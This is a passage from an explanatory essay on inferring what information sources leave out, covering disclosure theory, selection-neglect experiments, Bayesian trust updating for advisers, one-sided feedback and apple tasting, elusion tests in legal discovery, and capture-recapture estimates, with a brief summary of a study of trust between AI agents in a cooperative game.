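Her caution hurts honest sellers, though. When a seller really has no report, his car is worth 0.5 on average, but she will pay only 0.414. A seller hiding a score of 0.1 also gets 0.414, far more than his car is worth. About 71% of the silent sellers have no report, but she can't tell which, so she has to offer them all the same price.

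How suspicious she should be depends on how likely it is that the source knows something. If a fraction p of sellers have a report, the same reasoning gives

s = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The threshold is 0.333 when p = 0.75 and 0.091 when p = 0.99. It falls to 0 as p approaches 1, as in Milgrom's argument, but stays well above 0 until p is very close to 1. Even if only one seller in a hundred lacks a report, those with the worst 9% of scores can hide their scores.

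This is a reason to suspect a professional's silence more than an amateur's. A dealer routinely inspects every car, while a neighbour selling his own may never have looked under the bonnet. The dealer may also have a reputation to protect, but the calculation leaves that out because it covers a single sale between strangers.

### Do listeners become sceptical enough?

The disclosure argument also requires buyers who reason about why they haven't seen a report. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Every sender had a number to show, so Dye's exception didn't apply. If everyone had reasoned as Milgrom assumes, senders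 would have shown every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw nothing.

Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing numbers, which benefits senders. For example, if senders withhold only 1s and 2s, a missing number is 1.5 on average, but a receiver who forgets that senders choose what to show will guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

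Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when players did not get repeated feedback. People who often find out what a source was hiding may therefore be less prone to it, but such feedback is rare. A used-car buyer may discover a worn clutch after a month and never learn whether the dealer knew about it.

Receivers in this game may have trusted the senders too much because they misjudged the senders' motives. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed this possibility by using a computer as the source. The computer had nothing to gain, and participants knew the rule it used to choose what to show them.

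Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers. The computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. The participant then estimated the average, and Enke paid for accuracy. Before starting, participants had to answer questions that checked whether they understood the rule.

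In one task, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, or the computer would have shown them, and such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one. The median estimate was 110 in the control group but 120 among those who had to think of the missing numbers.

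The control group had 38 people and the group with missing numbers had 74, and each person did eight tasks. Enke placed their answers on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the simple average of the numbers on the screen. The group with missing numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their answers were also worth less money, averaging 6.33 euros compared with 10.32 in the control group.

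The averages combine two very different ways of answering. Across this version and two variants of it, about half of the participants were reasonably consistent from one task to the next. Of these, 87% either gave the correct answer or ignored the missing numbers completely, and hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. So the typical listener isn't slightly too trusting. Some people see the problem and solve it, while others don't seem to notice it.

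Three further versions of the experiment support this explanation. In the first, participants saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random, and estimated the average of all eight. Someone whose visible numbers averaged 130 should have answered 115, because the hidden four had an expected average of 100. Many participants again just averaged the numbers they saw, although there was no selection to correct for.

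In the second, Enke made the visible numbers harder to work with. Whenever a participant had guessed high, every missing number was a 70, so the gap was equally easy for everyone to fill. But people who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114 neglected the missing numbers more than people who saw 130 four times. Enke's explanation is that the arithmetic distracted them from thinking about what was missing. This should worry readers of complicated financial prospectuses, since working through the figures leaves less attention for those left out.

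In the third version, a note on the screen reminded participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see, which reduced neglect by about half. The reminder worked well for people who knew how many numbers were missing and what rule the computer followed. A homeowner can remind herself that the builder may have unhappy customers, but she still has to guess how many.

In another variant of Enke's experiment, 75 people first did six practice tasks and learned the right answer after each pair, but they showed no sign of neglecting the missing numbers any less afterwards. This seems to conflict with the result of Jin and colleagues, but participants may have learned different things from the two kinds of feedback. In the guessing game, a receiver who learns the secret number sees directly what a sender was hiding. In Enke's tasks, even a perfect estimate was often wrong because the missing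 numbers varied, so participants could blame their errors on bad luck. People who learn that a decision turned out badly, but not what they were missing, are closer to Enke's participants.

Selection can mislead people even when nobody decides to hide anything. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from the results of other people's investments. The bias was worse when those other people were more sophisticated, because skilled investors turn down most bad projects. The results others see therefore look better than the projects on offer, and someone who copies these investors without their judgement will be too optimistic.

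### When rival sources help

If one interested source can't be trusted to mention everything, a listener might consult its rivals. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that political and legal thinkers have long believed that competition brings out information. This belief has motivated protections for free speech and a free press, media ownership rules, and trials in which each side presents its own case.

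Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among sources may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not enough if she is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It does help such a listener if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the crucial condition is that whatever the truth is, some source wants it known.

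In the used-car example, suppose a trusting buyer assumes a quality of 0.5 when nobody shows her a report. The seller has a report half the time and shows it only if the score is above 0.5. Now add a second source, whose chance of having a report doesn't depend on whether the seller has one. It could be an agent who earns a commission on the sale and so shows the same scores as the seller would, or a rival dealer who wants her to buy elsewhere and shows only scores below 0.5.

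| Who might show the buyer a report | Average quality when nobody does | How much she overestimates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller alone | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| The seller, and an agent who has a report half the time | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The seller, and a rival who has a report half the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| The seller, and a rival who has a report 10% of the time | 0.429 | 0.071 |

The equally well-informed rival eliminates the buyer's error. She still sees no report for half the cars, but good and bad cars are now equally likely to be among them, so her naive assumption of 0.5 is correct on average. She doesn't need to understand strategy, because the two dealers' biases cancel out.

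A rival source does little to help a decision-maker if it rarely has anything to report. Competition between a company and its critics often has this weakness. A consumer group may want to publicise every fault in a car, but the manufacturer has the test results.

If the buyer goes on assuming 0.5 when she sees no report, adding the agent nearly doubles her error. With two people looking for good news to show her, a good car is less likely to go without a visible report, so she should be more pessimistic when she sees none. She may even feel safer, because two people have told her about the car and neither mentioned a problem. A sophisticated buyer would gain from the agent's presence, because she would lower her estimate to 0.333 when she saw no report, and both people would then show her more reports.

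Sources that compete with each other can still share an interest in people overlooking a particular fact. American cigarette makers competed for smokers in the early 1950s, but none would have gained by convincing the public that cigarettes cause cancer. In January 1954, most of the large companies jointly published a newspaper advertisement that called the evidence inconclusive. A smoker could have learned a good deal about filters and flavour by comparing every brand's claims, but very little about whether to smoke.

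The patient with back pain faces a smaller version of this problem when she consults both a surgeon and a physiotherapist. Each has a reason to tell her if the other's treatment often fails. But if pain like hers usually goes away within weeks without treatment, both would lose a patient by saying so. Her health insurer would save money if she knew, so it might tell her. But the insurer would also save money if she never heard about an expensive treatment that works, so she would do better to listen to the surgeon about that.

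## How should trust change as dealings repeat?

Someone who meets a car dealer once has to guess what his silence means, but a person who returns to the same source for years can judge its silence better, because she will have learned some of what it left out. A client may discover in March that her financial adviser never mentioned the exit fee on a fund, and in June that he never mentioned a tax deadline. She then has to decide how much less to trust him, and in what respect.

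According to Paglieri and Castelfranchi, a listener who gets information of exactly the quality she expected has learned nothing new about the source and can keep her opinion of it. If the information is better or worse than she expected, she should change her opinion, and the bigger the surprise, the bigger the change.

Which opinion to revise depends on what went wrong. If the adviser quotes the wrong interest rate, the fault may lie in his competence (he doesn't know the rate) or his honesty. If he tells her something irrelevant or leaves out the exit fee, the fault may lie in his understanding of what she needs or in his honesty. Paglieri and Castelfranchi separate competence from understanding because a source can know a subject well but have little idea what the listener needs to hear about it, or the reverse. They treat honesty as one trait in both cases because they think lying and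 deliberately leaving things out show the same attitude.

### How much to revise

A simple rule that fits the first step is

new estimate = old estimate + r × (result − old estimate)

where the estimate is the share of a source's items that the listener expects to be relevant, the result is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for an irrelevant one, and r sets how fast she learns. Suppose the client expects 80% of what her adviser tells her to be relevant, and r is 0.1. A relevant item raises her estimate to 82%, and an irrelevant one lowers it to 72%. If 80% is correct, she will get about four small rises for each large fall, and they cancel out.

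But r should shrink as she checks more items. If her estimate rests on n earlier items, a sensible value is 1/(n + 1), which makes the estimate equal to the share of relevant items so far. If four of his first five items were relevant, one irrelevant item lowers her estimate from 80% to 67%. If 80 of his first 100 were relevant, it lowers her estimate only to 79%. So she still learns something when a source performs as expected, because even though her estimate stays the same, she has reason to hold it more firmly.

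Someone who relies on a source may also be wrong about whether an item was relevant. Paglieri and Castelfranchi suggest that the less sure she is of her own judgment, the more benefit of the doubt she can reasonably give a source she trusts.

### Which quality to blame

Paglieri and Castelfranchi find the second step much harder. They say people can usually think of a plausible cause for a source's failure and use it to decide what to revise. Sometimes they need to revise nothing, as when a friend gives the wrong train times because of a last-minute strike he could not have known about. If the source had something to gain, the listener has more reason to suspect dishonesty.

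*Trusting the messenger and the message* (Villata, Paglieri and colleagues, 2012) presented a model that gave a source separate ratings for competence and sincerity on each subject. Paglieri and Castelfranchi, who were extending that model, accept this for competence, since a doctor knows about medicines and a mechanic about cars, and they think understanding may vary by subject too. But they argue that honesty varies with what the source stands to gain. A suspicious wife won't believe her husband when he says he has been faithful, but she will believe him if he confesses to an affair, even though the subject is the same.

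Their scheme seems to leave out ignorance, which can't explain an omission as they define it. But when the client discovers the tax deadline, she doesn't yet know whether her adviser had heard of it. Listeners do seem to consider whether a speaker is ignorant. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* argues that even children infer how much a speaker knows from how informative the speaker is. So until the client finds out, part of her doubt should fall on his competence. She can often settle the matter by asking him when he learned of the deadline, though a dishonest adviser may lie about that too.

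### Models that count and models that measure

Villata, Boella and colleagues (2013) tried to write such rules precisely enough for a computer to follow. *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust using Argumentation Theory* represents both claims and sources as arguments that other arguments can attack. In its running example, a judge hears several witnesses and accepts a witness's claim only if someone she trusts supports it. Each successful attack on a witness's claims also counts against the witness, and once the number of successful attacks passes a threshold, the judge stops trusting him. She then also rejects his other claims, unless someone else supports them.

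The threshold matches how people often put up with a few failures and then give up on a source altogether. But a witness one failure short of it has the same standing as one with a perfect record, because the judge either trusts a witness or doesn't. No number of good reports can make her trust him more. Villata, Boella and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a numerical model could represent rising trust.

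*Trusting the messenger because of the message* (Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2014) models trust as a matter of degree. The quality of a message changes the listener's estimates of the source's sincerity and of its competence on the subject. How much each estimate changes depends partly on how far the message reduces her uncertainty and partly on social comparison. But sincerity and competence are the only qualities of a source in the model, so it cannot separately represent a source that is honest and well informed but misunderstands its audience.

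In another model with degrees, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2015), in *A Computational Model of Trust Based on Message Content and Source*, calculate trust and distrust separately. One part of the calculation uses how acceptable the listener finds the source's arguments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust = max(0, lowest + highest − 1)

distrust = max(0, 1 − lowest − highest)

If a source's arguments range from 0.6 to 0.9, it gets a trust of 0.5 and no distrust. If they range from 0.1 to 0.6, it gets no trust and a distrust of 0.3. The formulas use only the best and worst arguments, so a source with 99 arguments at 0.9 and one at 0.1 gets zero trust and zero distrust, the same as a source with one of each.

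In this model, trust can rise when a source agrees with what the listener already believes. Agreement is reasonable evidence of accuracy but a poor guide to relevance, because people often most need to hear what they don't yet believe. The other part of the calculation helps because it compares the source's goals with the listener's. For example, it distinguishes a source that can succeed only if the listener does from one whose goals conflict with hers.

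### Three kinds of adviser

Bayes' rule offers a way to take both steps at once. Suppose the client thinks there is an 80% chance that her adviser is good, a 15% chance that he means well but misunderstands what she needs, and a 5% chance that he is self-serving. Sometimes he would profit from her not knowing something, as with the exit fee on a fund that pays him a commission. Sometimes he has nothing to gain either way, as with the tax deadline. She expects the three kinds of adviser to leave out relevant items at these rates:

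| | Good | Misunderstands her | Self-serving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her initial probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Omits an item when silence pays him | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Omits an item when it doesn't | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Suppose that of 1,000 such advisers, 800 are good, 150 misunderstand their clients and 50 are self-serving. All of them should tell a client about an exit fee, but 40 of the good ones, 45 of those who misunderstand their clients and 40 of the self-serving ones fail to mention it. A client who discovers this omission should therefore think there is a 32% chance that her adviser is good, 36% that he misunderstands her and 32% that he is self-serving. If he leaves out the tax deadline instead, the numbers of advisers who would do so are 40, 45 and 5, and the chances are 44%, 50% and 6%.

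Either omission should shake her confidence, but only the one that pays him gives her much reason to doubt his honesty. She would also be wrong to judge him by her surprise alone. At the start, she should expect a 12.5% chance that he omits an item when silence pays him and a 9% chance when it doesn't. The omitted deadline is therefore more surprising, but it should weaken her belief that he is good by less. An omission is evidence about him only if the three kinds of adviser would make it at different rates. All three would have left out the strike equally often, because nobody could have foreseen it, so its omission gives her no evidence about him, however surprised she is.

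### Why the pattern matters more than the number

Suppose the client later learns of six things that her adviser should have told her. Silence would have paid him on two of them and not on the other four. He told her four of the six. What she should conclude depends on which two he left out:

| The two items he omitted | Good | Misunderstands her | Self-serving | Chance he omits the next item if silence pays | Chance if it doesn't |
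| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both where silence paid | 6% | 13% | 81% | 69% | 12% |
| One of each | 30% | 59% | 11% | 28% | 20% |
| Both where it didn't | 33% | 66% | 0.3% | 22% | 22% |

A client who only counted omissions would treat all three rows alike. If both omissions paid him, she should stop relying on him to tell her about fees. But she can still ask him about tax deadlines, and he is more likely to mention one than the adviser in the bottom row is. If neither omission paid him, he probably doesn't understand what she needs, so she may get better advice by telling him more about her plans. This should help if he had misunderstood her, but not if he had understood her all along.

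The calculation treats each omission as separate evidence. But if the adviser left out two things because he wrongly believed she was retiring at 60, the omissions are closer to one mistake than two. The calculation also assumes that she eventually learns of everything relevant, although her records will usually lack the items he withheld.

The pattern also affects how quickly she should regain trust. After one omission that didn't pay him, he would have to tell her seven relevant things of the same kind before she was again at least 80% confident that he was good. So her trust should fall quickly and return slowly even if she bears no grudge. If the omission did pay him, he could restore that confidence with five disclosures against his interest, such as telling her about a cheaper fund that pays him nothing. He would need 26 if he told her only things he had no reason to hide, because a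 self-serving adviser would usually mention those too.

### Scoring the choice as it looked in advance

These rates apply to items that an adviser should have mentioned given what he could have known. Suppose he doesn't tell the client about a remote chance that parliament will tax her fund more heavily, and two years later it does. An adviser of any of the three kinds would have left this out, because he could have listed a hundred equally unlikely events. The client should therefore stay 80% confident that he is good. If she counts it as an ordinary omission because it cost her money, her confidence will wrongly fall to 44%.

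A client should be just as careful about her adviser's omissions that did no harm. If he forgot to mention that a fund locked up her savings for five years, and she happened not to need the money, he still left out something she ought to have known. Counting only the omissions that hurt her is outcome bias. She should ask what a well-informed adviser who understood her plans would have told her at the time, and answer without using what she has learned since.

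### How well do people and machines do this?

Even children notice when a teacher leaves something out, and they rate the teacher lower for it. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teacher show one interesting function of a toy to a learner who knew nothing about it. For some children, the toy had only that function. For others, it had three more that the teacher never showed (Gweon and Asaba, 2018). The children who knew about the other functions gave the teacher a lower rating, although both groups saw the same demonstration. Four-year-olds can do this too, but apparently only after they have seen a teacher who shows everything.

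Gweon and colleagues conclude from a second experiment that children who have reason to doubt a teacher explore more, to make up for what the teacher may have left out. The children in Bonawitz's experiments had no such reason and explored little after a demonstration. The client should explore more because she has reason to doubt her adviser. After he leaves out one item that he had no reason to hide, she should expect him to omit 18% of such items in future instead of 9%, so looking for them herself becomes about twice as worthwhile.

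The children in the first experiment knew what the teacher had left out, but adults often don't know what a source has omitted. Adults do well with clear feedback and worse without it. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine living on a planet where one of two policies, blue or green, was better. A news station reported how many of its five experts endorsed each policy. Participants chose a policy, rated their confidence and then received feedback. Some stations were helpful, some random and some usually wrong. Others favoured blue, with each expert endorsing it 90% of the time when it was better and half the time when green was better.

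A listener should interpret the same report very differently depending on the station. If three of the five experts at a helpful station endorse blue, and each expert is right 75% of the time, there is a 75% chance that blue is better. At a station that favours blue, the chance is 19%, because nearly all of its experts would have endorsed blue if it were better.

Schulz and colleagues found that people started out assuming a station was helpful, then generally learned which stations to believe, roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. When the feedback was unreliable, they still learned but struggled to notice bias. The experiment tested misleading endorsements, not omissions, but it suggests that a self-serving adviser may be especially hard to recognise when his client gets only occasional, unclear evidence of what she should have known.

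*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies how AI agents revise their trust in each other. Chen had language models play a game in which four agents try to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle and can pay a coin to check another agent's answer. An agent that tries a wrong password dies, but if no agent tries a password, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when its answers would be wrong.

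Chen measured a model's trust by how much less often it checked its teammates than the same model did with no memory of earlier games. With a partner that was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. The other two, both smaller models, changed less, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed.

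After the partner gave a wrong answer, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at that partner. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake, more than they would have if the partner had always been right. This too is a choice about where to place blame, but among teammates rather than among one teammate's qualities.

Two failures in a row also caused more lasting suspicion than two failures far apart. With Sonnet, 57% of checks went to the culprit after consecutive failures and 24%, about its normal share, after spaced ones. In the three-adviser calculation, the order of omissions makes no difference. Order could reasonably matter if a partner's reliability changes over time, but then the spaced failures should usually cause more suspicion, because the second of them was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry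 forward something like a short story about their partner, and that two failures together make a clearer story.

The model that never came to trust its partner had the worst score in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends on the game's heavy penalty for delay, and Chen ran only five or ten repetitions of most conditions. The study tested whether a partner's answers were correct, not whether they were relevant. The game fixed in advance which four answers the team needed, so no agent had to judge what its teammates ought to know or wonder what they had left out.

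### Advisers who know that someone is keeping score

A clever adviser will realise that his client is learning about him and adjust his behaviour, which we have so far assumed stays the same. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studied a client who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each dealing she finds out whether he told the truth. An enemy gains from deceiving her but then loses his influence, so he may tell the truth while little is at stake, which may earn him her trust, and deceive her when more is at stake.

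Suppose the client is 90% sure that her adviser is a friend. If he is an enemy, he could make 50 euros by hiding a small fee this year, or 20,000 by hiding a large one when she invests her pension in five years. He would be foolish to risk the 20,000 for 50. If an enemy would certainly disclose the small fee, disclosing it is no evidence that he is a friend, and she should still be only 90% sure after ten disclosures. If an enemy would hide a small fee half the time, one disclosure should raise her confidence to 95%, and ten should make her almost certain.

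This weakens the earlier conclusion that five disclosures against his interest can restore her trust. They count for much less if he gave up little by making them and was hoping for a large gain. Even if he has been faultless about small fees, she should get a second opinion before investing her pension. His record would be better evidence if it included times when staying silent would have earned him about as much as it would now.

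In Sobel's model, an enemy can deceive the listener only once, because she always finds out. But an adviser who leaves things out may never be caught, so he may be able to exploit the same trust repeatedly.

An honest adviser may also change her advice to protect her reputation. Stephen Morris, another economist, showed this in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his main example, a social scientist who isn't racist advises a policymaker on affirmative action and has concluded that the policy would not work. If she says so, the policymaker may suspect that she is racist and ignore her advice in future. She may therefore recommend a policy that she believes is mistaken. In Morris's model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants to be useful later. If future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, her advice may convey no information.

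The financial adviser can face the same problem. Suppose a fund that pays him a commission is the best choice for 30% of clients. Good advisers, who make up 80% of advisers, recommend it only to those clients, while greedy ones recommend it to everybody. Out of 100 advisers who each see one client, 24 good ones and 20 greedy ones recommend the fund. A client who hears the recommendation should lower her confidence that her adviser is good from 80% to 55%. If he recommends something else, she can be certain he is good.

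Her reasoning is correct, but it gives a good adviser a reason not to mention the fund even when it would suit her best. To look honest, he might also dwell on the minor drawbacks of anything that pays him a commission. As she relies more on such signs, he gains more by producing them, and they become weaker evidence of his honesty.

She can weaken this incentive by asking him to compare the fund with its main rivals on cost, risk and access to her money, and by judging the recommendation on that comparison. She could also pay him a fixed fee and have him give up commissions. He could then recommend the fund as suited to her without looking greedy or losing her trust.

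## How can anyone check what a source left out?

A client can learn from her adviser's omissions only if she finds out about them, and most omissions never come to light. Suppose the owner of a bakery pays a consultant to read official notices for her. In a year he goes through 1,000 notices and forwards the 50 that he thinks matter to her business. She reads all 50 and finds that 40 of them do. She can then fill in half of this table:

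| | Relevant to her | Irrelevant to her | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not told | ? | ? | 950 |

The top row gives the consultant's precision, which is 40/50, or 80%. His recall also depends on the bottom row:

recall = 40 / (40 + relevant notices he left out)

The share of relevant notices that he passed on could be anywhere from 4%, if all 950 of the other notices were relevant, to 100%, if none of them were. She can't tell from her records where in that range it falls.

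More years with the same consultant give her a better estimate of his precision, but not of his recall. After one year, a 95% confidence interval for his precision runs from 66% to 90%. After ten years with the same results, it runs from 76% to 83%. But all ten years of results go into the top row, because she sees only what he sends. She could easily mistake good evidence that what he sends is worth reading for evidence that he sends everything worth reading.

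A few omissions do surface, mostly those that cause visible trouble. If the consultant overlooks a new rule about allergen labels, she may find out when an inspector fines her, but she will probably never hear of a grant he overlooked that she could have applied for. So the number of omissions she discovers is only a minimum for the number he made.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call a problem of this kind "apple tasting". Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit Helmbold and colleagues with first studying it in 2000. Someone receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but she learns whether an apple was good only if she tastes it.

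Many real decisions have this structure. People seldom look through the mail their spam filter sets aside, so the filter gets corrections mostly for the mail it lets through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if the judge releases him. Similarly, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses why learners who always act on their current best guess do poorly under such conditions. If a bank wrongly believes that florists never repay, it will turn every florist away, and its loan records will never show the mistake.

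Two extreme cases from Raman and colleagues show how lopsided the problem is. In the first, only one variety of apple is bad, and the taster doesn't know which. She can taste everything until she bites into a bad apple and then avoid that variety, so she makes only one mistake.

In the other case, every variety is rotten except one. If somebody told her the truth about every apple, she could discard them all until she heard that she had thrown away a good one, and again she would make one mistake. But if she learns only about the apples she tastes, she has to taste some that she expects to be rotten, because discarding an apple teaches her nothing. With 10,000 apples, she might taste one in every hundred at random. She would then taste at most about 100 rotten apples and could expect to throw away about 100 good ones before tasting one, for a total of about 200 mistakes instead of one.

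This agrees with a general bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved. If a learner who always hears the truth would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋, then a learner with one-sided feedback can keep the expected number of mistakes over T items to

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

Here M₊ is 0, M₋ is 1 and T is 10,000, which gives 200. The number of wrong rejections is under the square root with T, so each one adds more to the bound the longer the process goes on. Raman and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this growth when only one variety is good. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the taster a method that uses no randomness and works whenever learning is possible at all, though its bound on mistakes is somewhat higher.

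The bakery owner is in a worse position than the taster. The taster holds every apple before deciding, but the owner never sees the 950 notices the consultant doesn't forward. The remedy is similar, though, in that the owner will have to spend some effort on items she expects to be worthless.

### Sources that people give up on

One-sided feedback also affects which sources people consult. Someone who gets two bad tips from a new colleague may stop asking him, and then she won't hear his good ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied the idea to how people judge each other. A bad first impression makes further contact less likely, so it lasts longer than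 a good one. The bad impression is more likely to change if the two people keep meeting anyway, for example as neighbors.

The bias appears even if nobody gives up completely and everybody calculates correctly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) works through a case that we can apply to a newspaper columnist. Suppose the quality of her columns varies around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Each new reader tries two columns. Readers who like them on average read ten more, and the rest read one more. Each reader then averages the quality of all the columns they have read. The mean of these averages is −0.14, and 59% of readers end up with a negative average, although the true value is 0.

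This is because later columns dilute a good start more than a bad one. If a reader's first two columns average +1, ten more columns that score 0 lower his overall average to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single column that scores 0 raises it only to −2/3.

A reader who uses Bayes' rule allows for having seen only a few columns. Denrell proves that such readers judge the columnist correctly on average, but that most of them still underestimate her if readers with better early impressions read more. The average is correct because a minority overestimate her by a larger amount.

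*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether one-sided feedback also makes people too distrustful of strangers. According to *The Trust Gap*, Jeremy Dean's article about the study, 120 participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with 7.50 euros. Money they handed over could grow to 30 euros, and the recipient could return half or keep it all. Over 56 videos, participants expected 52% of the people to share, but 80% did.

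Some participants then learned what every person in the videos had decided, including the people they hadn't trusted. These participants' estimate rose to 71%, and they handed over their money 70% of the time. Participants who got feedback only about the people they had trusted, or no feedback at all, remained more cynical.

So complete feedback reduces the error, but this doesn't show that one-sided feedback caused it, since the participants were already pessimistic before the study. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports another explanation, that underestimating others protects people from serious mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, because people could have a useful tendency towards caution and also lack the experience that would show them when they are too cautious.

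People may also get more of this experience than their beliefs would suggest. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two earlier studies in which participants estimated a 45% and a 59% chance that a stranger would return money, while 79% and 90% of strangers did. Given the participants' reluctance to gamble, only 30% should have handed over their money, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues think that people trust strangers partly because refusing would insult them. If so, people who are cynical about strangers still get some feedback on whether their cynicism is justified, because they are too polite to refuse.

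These experiments were about money, but the person who stopped asking her colleague for tips is in much the same position. If she had overrated him, she would have kept asking and learned her mistake from his bad tips. But bad tips only reveal that a source's precision is overrated. Someone who overrates a source's recall can keep listening for decades without finding out.

### Reading a sample of what the source discarded

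Lawyers have a practical way to estimate recall. In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have to search millions. It usually searches with keywords or with software that learns from lawyers' decisions. To estimate how many relevant documents the search missed, someone can read a random sample of the documents it rejected. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

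The bakery owner can do the same with the notices. Suppose she randomly picks 100 of the 950 the consultant left out and finds that 2 are relevant. If the whole pile is like her sample, 2% of the 950, or 19 notices, were relevant. The consultant's recall is then 40/59, or 68%. He has missed almost a third of what she needed, even though 98% of the pile was irrelevant.

The estimate is very rough. With 2 relevant notices in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for missed notices runs from about 2 to 67, which puts his recall between 37% and 95%.

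Even if she finds no relevant notices in a sample of 100, he may have missed many. If 2.95% of the 950 discarded notices were relevant, he would have missed about 28 and his recall would be about 59%, yet she would still have a 5% chance of finding none in her sample. So after a clean sample, she can be 95% confident only that his recall is at least that high. To be equally confident that it is above 90%, she would have to read about 430 of the 950 and find nothing relevant.

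A sample of about a thousand documents that a search left out gives a narrower estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents found, when the search has found many relevant ones. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, written for specialists in electronic evidence, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Its recall was still between 83% and 99%, which implies that it had found roughly 4,000.

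American courts have ordered such tests. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), Judge Iain Johnston applied the elusion test to an ordinary keyword search, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) explains. The court considered the burden reasonable and proportionate, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. The test matters because the side that chose the keywords may not know which words the other side's employees used.

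The result depends on who judges the sample. According to the law firm Sidley, the party that produced the documents normally reviews the sample. A consultant who didn't realise that a notice about nut oils matters to a bakery will probably miss this again when he reviews his own discards, and a dishonest one can just call the notice irrelevant again. It is better for the owner to judge the sample herself, though she may also miss the point of an obscure notice.

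Errors in the items that the source did report can also distort the estimate. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discards can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers already marked as relevant or irrelevant. If a second review showed that only 30 of the bakery's 40 "relevant" notices were actually relevant, the consultant's recall would be 30/49, or 61%, instead of 68%.

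A sample is much more likely to reveal widespread carelessness than one deliberate omission. If the consultant overlooked 19 relevant notices, a sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If he hid a single notice, the chance is 10.5%. Hiding one notice also barely lowers his recall, which would be 40/41, or 98%, even if that notice mattered more than the other 40 together. To discourage him, the penalty would have to be more than eight and a half times what he gains by hiding it. He can also avoid the risk by removing the notice from the pile before she draws her sample.

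Many sources keep no record of what they left out, so there is nothing to sample. A doctor, for example, doesn't list everything he considered mentioning but didn't. His patient could pick ten entries at random from the full leaflet for her drug and ask him whether each one matters in her case. This would show her some of what he left out, but not facts he knows that aren't in the leaflet.

### Comparing two sources

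Someone who can't see what a source left out may be able to use a second source to estimate how many items are missing. The method comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor and colleagues (1996) applied this method to searches of the medical literature, noting that epidemiologists already used it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records had missed. *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, by Airey, Spoor and colleagues, describes a group that searched the database MEDLINE and went through journals by hand to compile a register of diabetes trials. The overlap between the two searches gave an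 estimate of how many trials both had missed.

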